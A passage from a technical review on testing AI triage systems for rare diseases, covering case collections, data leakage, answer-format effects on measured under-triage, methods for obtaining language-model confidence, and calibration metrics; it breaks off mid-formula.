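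Cases that a dataset labels as early may include more information than a triage nurse would have. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) explains that the "screening" cases in RareArena stop before diagnostic tests such as whole-genome sequencing or pathogen detection. They may still include routine blood tests and scans, so many of these patients are probably well past triage. *DxDirector* rebuilds RareArena cases to start much earlier, with only the chief complaint (the main problem that brought the patient in).

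The form of the input may matter as well as its timing. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 twice on 75 of the Beijing cases, once with phenotype terms and once with the text of the record. It ranked the right disease first in 52.0% of cases with the terms and 45.3% with the text. The difference is five patients, too few to show that either form is better.

A test that supplies ready-made phenotype terms also skips the step of extracting them from the record, which often fails. When GPT-4 extracted terms from 87 records, its F1 score against physicians' lists was 24.5%. (F1 combines the share of true terms found with the share of reported terms that are correct.) In one record it shortened "shortness of breath after walking up three flights of stairs" to "shortness of breath", and in another it missed a low potassium result. A hospital that plans to give the system nurses' notes should use such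 notes in its test cases.

### What the existing collections can show

Four collections could supply the rare-disease cases, though none was built for triage.

| Collection | Cases | Diseases | Origin | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store, version 0.1.27 | 10,374 | 780 | Published case reports | Phenotype terms, about 14 per patient |
| RareBench (2024), main diagnostic task | 2,185 | 421 | Public datasets and one Beijing hospital | Phenotype terms |
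| RareArena, screening task | 49,760 | 4,597 | Published case reports | Text, cut before confirming tests |
| MIMIC-RD | 145 | 120 | Hospital discharge notes | Phenotype terms, about 128 per patient |

The Phenopacket Store is the best of the four for studying the rarest diseases, with 4,780 ultra-rare cases. Each record cites the publication it came from, so testers can check for overlap with other data. The collection keeps growing, so results from different versions are not comparable. *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* describes an earlier version with 6,668 records of 475 diseases, drawn from 959 publications. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports the average of 14 terms per patient for a subset of that version. The collection covers inherited and chromosomal diseases, so testers can't use it for the immune-mediated clotting disorder that needs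 urgent plasma exchange. It also has no patients with common diseases or clinical notes of any kind.

RareBench combines cohorts from different countries, so it is useful for checking whether a result holds elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues ran their phenotype ranker, unchanged, on the ultra-rare patients in three of these cohorts. It ranked the right disease first in 19.8% of 177 patients in one, none of 27 in another, and 53.8% of 39 in the third. The pooled figure of 23.0% is therefore a poor guide to how the ranker would perform at a new hospital. Chen and colleagues removed cases with fewer than three phenotype terms from RareBench as low in quality. That is sensible for a test of diagnosis, but a triage nurse often has that little information.

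*RareAlert* (2026) also uses the name RareBench for an unrelated collection of 158,666 cases, 119,929 of them patients without a rare disease. The *RareLens* paper calls its closely related dataset RarelensBench. Anyone quoting an accuracy "on RareBench" should give the year and the number of cases.

*RareArena* covers by far the most diseases, and its cases are text, which is closer to what a language model would receive in a hospital. A program assembled the cases, and two physicians evaluated the results for leaked answers, faithfulness to the original report and complexity. But doctors tend to publish striking or instructive cases, so even a set of 49,760 may not represent ordinary patients with the same diseases.

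*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the four to come entirely from routine hospital records. The researchers used a language-model program to look for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. The program found candidate diseases in 223 patients. Four medical students reviewed these, and at least three agreed on a rare disease in 145 patients. The researchers searched the notes because more than half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct match among the ICD codes hospitals use, so a search by hospital code would have missed many patients.

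The best of five open-weight models ranked the right disease first for about 20% of the diseases in MIMIC-RD. This shows that models struggle to pick the relevant findings out of a long list. It shows much less about triage, because both the diseases and the findings came from discharge notes, which describe the whole hospital stay. A note may also mention a rare disease diagnosed years earlier that had little to do with the admission. The dataset also leaves out patients whose disease nobody recognised.

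A hospital can build more realistic test cases from its own archive. It can find patients who eventually received a confirmed rare diagnosis and use the notes from their first visits, written before anyone suspected the disease. The set would still omit patients who were never diagnosed, but the notes would be free of hindsight.

### Hindsight and circular matching

A doctor who knows the diagnosis looks for its features and records them, so the phenotype terms in a published case are likely to be more complete and more distinctive than those in a triage nurse's notes. Jiang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on this by deleting terms from each case, starting with the most distinctive. With 30% of the terms deleted, accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell from 25.6% to 16.6% for their ranker and from 18.6% to 5.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning off.

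They regard this as a worst case for the ranker, since a real nurse would miss some ordinary findings as well as distinctive ones. In another way the test is too easy, because it only removes findings, while real notes also contain wrong and irrelevant ones. Still, a model that loses more than two-thirds of its correct answers on this test may do far worse at first contact than on published cases.

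Test cases for phenotype rankers can also overlap with the disease profiles the rankers use, because curators compile those profiles from the literature, including the case reports that supply the test patients. For 60.6% of the ultra-rare cases in the Phenopacket Store, the patient's own publication was among the sources of the correct disease's profile, so the ranker was partly matching the patient against a description of that same patient.

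Jiang and colleagues applied two controls. The milder one deletes a finding from the correct disease's profile if the publication describing the patient is its only source. The stricter one deletes every finding that publication supports, even if other papers also report it.

| Control | Recall@1, less-rare | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.4% |
| Milder | 31.4% | 25.6% |
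| Stricter | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Without a control, the ranker seemed to do better on ultra-rare diseases than on less-rare ones. That advantage disappears with the milder control. Accuracy under this control is probably still too high, because one curator wrote nearly all the patient records and many of the disease profiles, and the other papers that support a finding often describe patients who are also in the collection. The stricter control makes accuracy too low, because it removes real medical knowledge whenever the patient's publication repeats it.

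The RareBench cohorts suggest that the true figure is nearer the milder result. Pooled accuracy was 23.0% on the three cohorts that other groups had curated independently. Accuracy on a fourth cohort, whose cases came from the same network of curators as the disease profiles, was 52.0%, close to the figure without any control. This is fairly good evidence that the overlap inflates the score, although the three independent cohorts differ too much to establish the exact accuracy.

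### Famous diseases

Neurofibromatosis type 1, an inherited condition that causes skin spots and tumours along the nerves, accounts for 405 of the 1,167 cases of less-rare diseases in the Phenopacket Store, or 34.7%. The five most frequent of the 81 diseases in this group account for 59.6% of its cases. A program that recognised only neurofibromatosis type 1 would score 34.7% averaged over patients and 1.2% averaged over diseases.

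The choice of average affects real systems almost as much. Jiang and colleagues report that the small language models' accuracy on less-rare diseases was about 40% for most models when averaged over patients, but about 10% when averaged over diseases. Their ranker scored 31.4% and 12.7%, respectively. On ultra-rare diseases, where no single disease makes up more than 9.7% of cases, the ranker's averages were closer, at 25.6% and 23.3%. The ranker therefore looks slightly worse on ultra-rare diseases than on less-rare ones when averaged over patients, but much better when averaged over diseases.

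Average accuracy over patients estimates how often the system is right in a clinic if the test has the same mix of diseases. Published collections rarely have that mix, so testers should also report average accuracy over diseases, which shows how broad the system's knowledge is. They can limit the number of patients per disease as well. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) used at most two patients per disease or gene from the Phenopacket Store, partly for balance and partly to save computing time.

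### Case reports in the training data

A model may have been trained on the same case reports used to test it. Yang and colleagues trained their specialised model on material that included 30,101 abstracts and full-text case reports of rare diseases. *RareDxR1* (2026) used 22,896 cases from RareArena, 20,901 of them for training and 1,025 for testing. Testing that model on all 22,896 cases would mostly test it on cases it was trained on.

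This overlap is much harder to remove from a language model than from a ranker. Researchers can delete a finding from a disease profile and run the ranker again, but they can't easily remove a case report from a trained model. Jiang and colleagues did not correct their language-model results for this overlap. Comparing an uncorrected language model with a ranker tested under the stricter control therefore favours the language model.

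The safest cases are unpublished or were published after the model's training ended. If the system can search the web, testers also need to block it from finding the reports. They can estimate how much prior exposure affects the score by running the model on older published cases and on new cases of the same diseases with similar amounts of detail. A much lower score on the new cases would suggest that the model memorized the old ones. A similar score would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have memorized both sets or neither.

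### A letter or a paragraph

Even with good cases, the required answer format can change the score. The best evidence comes from the ChatGPT Health study. It was about emergencies, so it doesn't estimate how often a triage system misses a rare disease, but many testers would use a similar method.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 vignettes in 16 versions each, 960 in all. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians set the correct urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies.

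That percentage comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, the only four of the 60 for which emergency care was the sole acceptable answer. They describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, each with and without test results. The tool under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies outside the main set: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The tool under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. The under-triage rate would be 17% across all six emergencies.

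The prompt asked for a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence percentage. The tool had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models in four formats. Two of the formats used the same facts rewritten as a patient might put them, after a physician had checked the rewrites.

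| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six percentage points, but the highest rate of under-triage for the emergencies was three times the lowest. In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two language models graded these answers by their main recommendation and often recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", which is one level too low. When the tested models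 had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

A separate experiment with another asthma case showed the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 of 25 with letters to 25 of 25 with free text, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. So testers can't assume either format is the fair one.

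These results make 52% a poor estimate of how often AI systems in general under-triage emergencies, but they don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product, and they used one of the 16 versions. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six other models chose emergency care in all 12 responses to the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. That looks like a weakness in the product, unless the answer key is too strict, which the physician who audited the replication thought it was. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the replication can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

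Scoring is likely to be at least as difficult for rare diseases. A system might write, "Probably an allergy, but consider hereditary angioedema if antihistamines have not helped." This answer is useful for the woman in the emergency department. Testers who count only the first diagnosis would mark it wrong, while those who count any mention of the disease would give it as much credit as a firm recommendation to test for it. Testers need to decide how to score such answers before they start, and clinicians should read a sample of them in full.

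### A specification

A defensible test set for rare-disease triage should meet these conditions:

1. Each decision has its own answer key, fixed before the first run, with the separate labels of at least two clinicians.
2. Every prevalence class has a planned number of cases spread over many diseases. Diseases of undocumented prevalence form their own group, and each disease has a count of its publications.
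3. Patients without a rare disease come from the same source as the others and include people with similar symptoms.
4. Each case contains only what staff knew at first contact, in the form the system will receive in use.
5. The main results come from unpublished cases or cases published after the model's training ended. Testers report results on older published cases separately.
6. Any phenotype ranker runs with no leakage control, with the milder one and with the stricter one.
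7. Results include averages over patients and over diseases, the share of the largest disease in each group, and missed cases separately from false alarms.
8. The system answers each case both in free text and by choosing from fixed options, and clinicians check a sample of the free-text scores.
9. A repeat run leaves out the most distinctive findings, to show how far accuracy falls when the notes are poor.

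## Getting a confidence value from a language model

A good set of test cases shows how often a triage system is wrong. To detect overconfidence, testers also need a confidence value for each answer. They can ask the model for one, use the probabilities it computed while writing the answer, repeat the question and measure how well the answers agree, or train a small program to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity.

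These methods measure different things, and a value that separates right from wrong answers on common diseases may not do so on rare ones. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, and much of it from models released in 2024 or earlier. Those older results show how a method can fail, but not how often it fails with a late-2026 model.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model, even one that a hospital can reach only through a chat window, and it adds only a few words to the output. Some researchers instead send the question and the answer back to the model in a second request and ask only for the score.

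*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models released in 2024 or earlier on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties. Each model divided 100 points of confidence among the four options. According to the abstract, average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers. However, the paper's tables show a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B, and four of the weaker models were more confident when they were wrong. Across all 12 models, confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

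Comparing models by their confidence would also have misled a buyer. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%.

Newer models do better on this kind of test. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 medical subjects. The models gave their confidence scores in response to a second request. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. The ECE also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

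These errors are small partly because the questions were easy for the models. They got 85% to 91% of them right, so a model that always stated about 90% confidence would have looked well calibrated. Boie and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination, so their results don't show whether the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They also worded their prompt confusingly, asking the models to rate "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain.

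Stated confidence was less reliable for free-text answers, though this evidence also comes from older models. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports almost no correlation (0.124 at most) between stated confidence and accuracy when models explained radiology to patients. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their safety-critical errors.

Stated confidence does respond to how much information a model has about the patient. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) revealed cases to Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 in six stages, from a single sentence to the full record. Accuracy rose with each stage, and average stated confidence rose with it, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. Each correlation rests on only six points and doesn't show whether stated confidence was too high or too low. But a triage system whose confidence did not fall when the notes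 contained little information would be much harder to use safely.

### Stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues measured how well four small models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones on ultra-rare diseases. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model | Right on ultra-rare diseases (Recall@1) | AUROC of stated confidence |
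|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.7% | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2% | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.3% | 0.905 |

The number in each model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The two smallest models' confidence was close to useless, and the largest model's was very good. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B was right slightly more often than the 32B model. Size plausibly explains it, but four models, three of them from one family, are too few to establish that. The 7B result is also imprecise, because that model got only about 16 ultra-rare cases right.

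Even an AUROC of 0.905 is less useful than it sounds when right answers are this scarce. The 32B model gave roughly 39 right answers and 862 wrong ones. At that AUROC, a right answer ranks below 9.5% of the wrong ones on average, or about 80 of them.

Stated confidence is also coarse. The small models used only 5 to 14 different values across all the ultra-rare cases. For the 32B model, 140 cases tied for the highest score, so no threshold could have picked out the 90 most confident. Asking for more decimal places may spread the numbers out, but the extra digits might not carry any information.

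Stated confidence can work on these diseases in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With reasoning off, it was right on 18.6% of all ultra-rare cases but on about 76% of the tenth it was most confident about. The 76% figure was calculated with ties in confidence broken in the model's favour, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

### Making the model check its evidence

Making the model compare the patient's information with a description of the disease before it gives a score can improve its stated confidence. Ren and colleagues built MedConf to do this. The model first proposes a diagnosis. A search program then retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical texts, and the model condenses them into a list of expected symptoms, each marked by importance. The model labels each symptom as supported by the patient's information, missing from it or contradicted by it. The final score,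 from 0 to 100, depends on those labels. In the paper's example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model proposes appendicitis. The score is only 30 because decisive signs of appendicitis are missing.

This procedure could work well for the woman with the tight throat. A description of allergic swelling would probably mention hives and improvement with antihistamines. Neither fits her, so the confidence in "allergic reaction" should fall.

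On DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, MedConf's AUROC with Llama-3.1 was 0.129 higher than the average of 27 other methods. That average includes several poor methods, so beating it is a modest test, but Ren and colleagues report that MedConf also outperformed the best of them. MedConf has two likely weaknesses on rare diseases. It depends on finding a good description of the disease, which may not exist if the disease is known from only a handful of reports. It also checks only the diagnosis the model has proposed, so a common disease that fits the patient fairly well can get a high score even when a rare one fits better.

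### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability it gave to "B" can serve as its confidence. The model already computes these probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but they are available only if the provider releases them.

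*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models from 2024. On 2,522 questions from US licensing exams, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability, which was better for every model. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best threshold, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. The researchers chose the threshold on the same questions, which slightly inflates the result.

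The probabilities were still too high overall, so they were much better for ranking answers than for estimating accuracy. They also worked less well outside English. On a licensing exam from mainland China, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for one small model and 0.59 for another.

The models in that study answered with a letter and no explanation. If a model first writes out reasoning that ends in "so the answer is B", the probability of the final "B" may be close to 100% even if the reasoning is poor. Good results on letter-only answers may therefore not carry over to reasoning models.

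Disease names are harder to score than letters because most take several tokens. Ren and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which their model split into five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the rest of the name was easy to predict from there. The average probability over the five tokens was 0.754, which looks fairly confident.

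The confidence value depends heavily on how the token probabilities are combined. Suppose the first token of a disease name has a probability of 10% and each of the other four has 95%. The average is 78%, but the chance that the model would write the whole name is the product of the five probabilities, about 8%. Multiplying avoids the false confidence of the average, but it penalises long names and splits the probability among synonyms. Rare diseases often have long names and several synonyms, so neither calculation suits them.

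A system that rates urgency from 1 to 5 avoids this difficulty because its answer is a single token, like the letter answering a multiple-choice exam question. Token probabilities are therefore more promising for rating urgency than for naming a rare disease, although the exam results don't prove that they work for urgency ratings.

### When likelihood points the wrong way

Jiang and colleagues found a more serious failure in Qwen2.5-VL-32B when they used the average log probability of each answer's tokens as a confidence value. The AUROC of this value was good on less-rare diseases (0.79), but on ultra-rare diseases it was 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. For ultra-rare diseases, a randomly chosen wrong answer would therefore have a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen right one 64% of the time.

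A hospital that withheld the model's least likely answers would therefore lose a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones for patients with the rarest diseases, whom the rule was meant to protect. Reversing the rule wouldn't solve this, because low likelihood does signal an error on less-rare diseases, and nobody knows which group a new patient belongs to.

The finding comes from one model with few right answers, but its confidence interval lies entirely below 0.5, so it is unlikely to be chance. The cause is unknown, but the model may assign higher probabilities to the tokens in a common disease's name, even when that answer is wrong, than to those in the unfamiliar name of the right disease. The same model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.905 on these diseases, so it contained some usable information about the model's errors that the likelihood of the text didn't reflect.

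Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how token probabilities can reflect an irrelevant cue, in this case answer length. They took a 7B model's answers to 600 cases and divided the logarithm of each answer's probability by its length. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.872, but length alone reached 0.766 because longer answers happened to be right more often. The score could be much less useful at a hospital whose cases lacked that pattern.

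Many hospitals won't be able to read a model's token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave Claude and Gemini out of their study because neither provider released them in mid-2024, and Jiang and colleagues could not get usable ones from DeepSeek's service in 2026. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can always read them.

### Asking the same question ten times

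A third method, sample consistency, needs only the model's answers. The tester sends the same case several times, with the model's random variation switched on, and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* because earlier medical research had found it more reliable than stated confidence or token probabilities. They ran each question 15 times because earlier work had found little benefit from more runs.

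Answers in free text need sorting first, because "C1 inhibitor deficiency" and "hereditary angioedema" can mean the same disease. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Sample *K* answers to the same question.
2. Use a second language model to compare the answers in pairs, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
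3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, *p* = (answers in the group) / *K*.
4. Calculate the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, adding up over the groups.

*H* ranges from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to ln *K*, when every answer has a different meaning. Dividing *H* by ln *K* gives a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more uncertainty. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) credits this version, which counts answers and needs no token probabilities, to Farquhar and colleagues (2024).

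Suppose a system gives ten answers for the woman with the tight throat. Six mean an allergic reaction, in various wordings. Three mean hereditary angioedema, and one means swelling caused by a drug.

| Group | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic reaction | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Hereditary angioedema | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Drug-induced swelling | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

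The maximum entropy for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, so the normalised score is 0.90 / 2.30 = 0.39. Sample consistency would give a confidence of 60%. If the program had compared only the wording and all ten answers had been phrased differently, the score would have been 1, wrongly indicating maximum uncertainty.

Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided. If six answers say allergy and four say hereditary angioedema, the normalised score is 0.29. If six say allergy and the other four each name a different disease, it is 0.53, although sample consistency is 60% in both cases. The first result has lower entropy but may be more important to a doctor, because four answers naming the same dangerous disease are a good reason to test for it. A system that samples ten answers should therefore report the minority answers as well as the score.

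The same calculation works on lists of possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) collects several such lists for a patient and groups all the names by meaning. If the entropy is above a set threshold, the system flags the case for further review.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) found semantic entropy the strongest method overall on clinical questions. It worked well with nearly all the models tested, including the smallest, whereas stated confidence tended to be more reliable in larger models. Semantic entropy requires generating ten or more answers per patient and comparing them. For an emergency department that needs a rating within seconds, this may be practical only if the model generates the answers in parallel.

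### Ten copies of one error

Repeated sampling shows how consistently a model gives the same answer, but not whether that answer is true. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that answered a question five times, each time with the same wrong meaning. The semantic entropy was zero, so by that measure the wrong answer looked completely reliable.

Rare diseases make it likely that a model will answer consistently without enough evidence. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only known symptom is a fever. Influenza, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the answers should vary. But influenza is so common in the training text that the model keeps giving it, and the consistency score is high even though a fever alone isn't enough to identify the disease.

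More samples help little if the right answer is very unlikely. If a model has a 1% chance of naming hereditary angioedema on each run, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If the runs that miss it agree on an allergic reaction, the system will look almost certain. Song and colleagues found the same failure, in the form of repeated wrong specialties, in referral decisions, a task much closer to triage. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the 7B model was right on only 17.3% of the 600 cases, but the two most likely of its ten sampled answers were word for word the same in 87.7% of cases.

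Kim and colleagues built a test that provokes such errors. They wrote 100 questions in which familiar clues point to a wrong answer. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but has no brain. The best models of late 2024 answered 48% to 52% of the questions correctly, while five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days each time to produce some variation. Confidence based on agreement between the runs was higher than accuracy even in the best models, and the gap was wider in smaller ones.

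The label "confidently incorrect" means that a model was right in at most 4 of 15 runs. This shows persistent failure, but the wrong answers may have differed from run to run. DeepSeek-R1 fell into this category on 40% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. The questions weren't chosen for rare diseases, although a rare disease that resembles a common one can mislead a model in much the same way.

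Sampling can also exaggerate uncertainty. The program that groups answers may treat two unfamiliar names for one disease as different diagnoses, counting agreement as disagreement. Jiang and colleagues tested a different name-matching program on synonyms it had not been given. It found the right disease for 49.9% of the less-rare names but only 39.6% of the ultra-rare ones, and a grouping program may have similar trouble. According to *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, longer answers also tend to form more groups, and when nearly every answer has its own group, the entropy is about the same for every question. Testers can avoid much of this by asking for a short diagnosis and matching it to a list of synonyms.

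### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. The usual kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A trained probe needs only one pass through the model to score an answer. But training it requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and the hospital can read hidden states only if it runs the model itself or the provider gives access to them.

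In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each of 500 questions from a US licensing exam once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. The model read each pair, and the probe had to detect whether the answer was correct. On questions kept out of training, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.80. They chose the best-performing layer using the same questions they used for scoring, so these figures are slightly too high.

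A triage system receives text in many styles, so Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions in the style of a patient, a clinician's note and an informal message. The AUROC of a probe trained only on textbook wording fell by about 0.10 on the other styles. The probe did worst on the clinical notes, which are the most likely input in a hospital. Changing the medical specialty lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. But on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, it fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, which is little better than guessing. Rewriting those questions in the American format did not help. The probe had apparently learned something about how the first exam's wrong answers were written, and a hospital's real errors could differ from those answers as much as the Indian exam's did.

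The probe did no worse on rare diseases, with an equal or higher AUROC in all 16 combinations of model and writing style. This is encouraging, but the rare-disease questions were identified by keyword search, which missed questions that describe a disease without naming it, and those are harder for a triage system. The probe also scored answers supplied by the researchers, whereas in a deployed system it would have to score the system's own answers.

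The probe also tended to label correct statements as false when they contained an explicit negation. This is a more troubling weakness for triage, where negative findings such as "no hives" matter.

The raw scores were badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.34, so nobody should read them as probabilities before recalibration. A much simpler method, which did nearly as well, is to ask the model whether a given answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For the two larger models, this method's AUROC was within 0.01 of the probe's. A hospital with access to token probabilities should try it first.

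Probes can estimate other things besides correctness:

- *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) trains one to detect ambiguous medical questions. A note that says only "tight throat" is the sort of input it might catch.
- The semantic-entropy probes described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimate from a single pass the entropy that would otherwise require many samples. They would presumably also inherit its blindness to repeated errors.
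- *Reverse Probing* (2026) looks for unsupported statements in existing clinical summaries. Because it generates no new text, it cut the running time from 7–8 hours to under 20 minutes.

Outside medicine, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning. The probes were better calibrated when they read the hidden states after the model had worked out its answer than before. This supports the idea that hidden states contain information about a model's errors that its stated confidence leaves out, but it doesn't show how much of that information is present for diseases the model has learned little about.

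### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the data. When Ren and colleagues compared 27 variants on three medical datasets, stated confidence discriminated best on two sets of doctor–patient dialogues, while measures of agreement did best on exam cases. The entropy of Llama-3.1's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.766 on the exam cases but 0.501, about chance, on one set of dialogues. Sixteen of the variants needed access to token probabilities or internal states, so they can't be used with many commercial models.

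Stated confidence is a sensible starting point because it takes almost no extra computation and did well in the larger models on ultra-rare diseases. Testers with enough computing power should add repeated sampling and compare the two methods on their own cases. They should also calculate AUROC separately for each prevalence class to catch reversals like the one in the 32B model.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per case | Known failures |
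|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Any model | A few words, or one extra request | Too high; few distinct values; near chance on ultra-rare diseases in the smallest models |
| Stated confidence after an evidence check (MedConf) | Any model, plus a medical text search | A search and several requests | Needs a good description of the disease; checks only the proposed diagnosis |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost nothing | Long names inflate the average; worse than chance on ultra-rare diseases in one 32B model |
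| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | Token probabilities | One short request | Evidence comes from small models and exam questions |
| Sample consistency | Any model that allows random variation | 10–15 answers | A repeated error looks certain |
| Semantic entropy | As above, plus a program to group answers | 10 or more answers and their comparison | A repeated error scores zero; unrecognised synonyms and long answers inflate the score |
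| Internal probe | Hidden states and labelled training answers | One pass, after training | Can fail on a new dataset; rejects correct statements with negations; poorly calibrated |

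## Measuring and correcting calibration on rare diseases

Once testers have a confidence value for every answer, they can compare those values with how often the system is right. Papers often report one calibration error for the whole test set, which changes little even when the system is very badly calibrated on a small group, such as patients with rare diseases. A small group also has little effect on a correction fitted to the whole set, so the system can remain overconfident on rare diseases after the correction.

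### Five measures on one example

Suppose a triage system diagnoses 1,000 patients. Of these, 950 have common diseases, and the system is right for 85% of them, with 85% confidence in each answer. The other 50 have rare diseases, and the system is right for only 10 of them (20%), with 80% confidence in each answer.

Over all 1,000 patients, accuracy is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 20% = 81.75%, and average confidence is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 80% = 84.75%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 60 percentage points for the rare diseases but by only 3 points overall, so the pooled figures make the system look well calibrated.

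| Measure | Common (950) | Rare (50) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 20% | 82% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.520 | 0.147 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Wrong with at least 80% confidence | 15% | 80% | 18% |

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between accuracy and average confidence, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

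ECE = Σ (*n*ᵇ / *N*) × |accuracyᵇ − confidenceᵇ|

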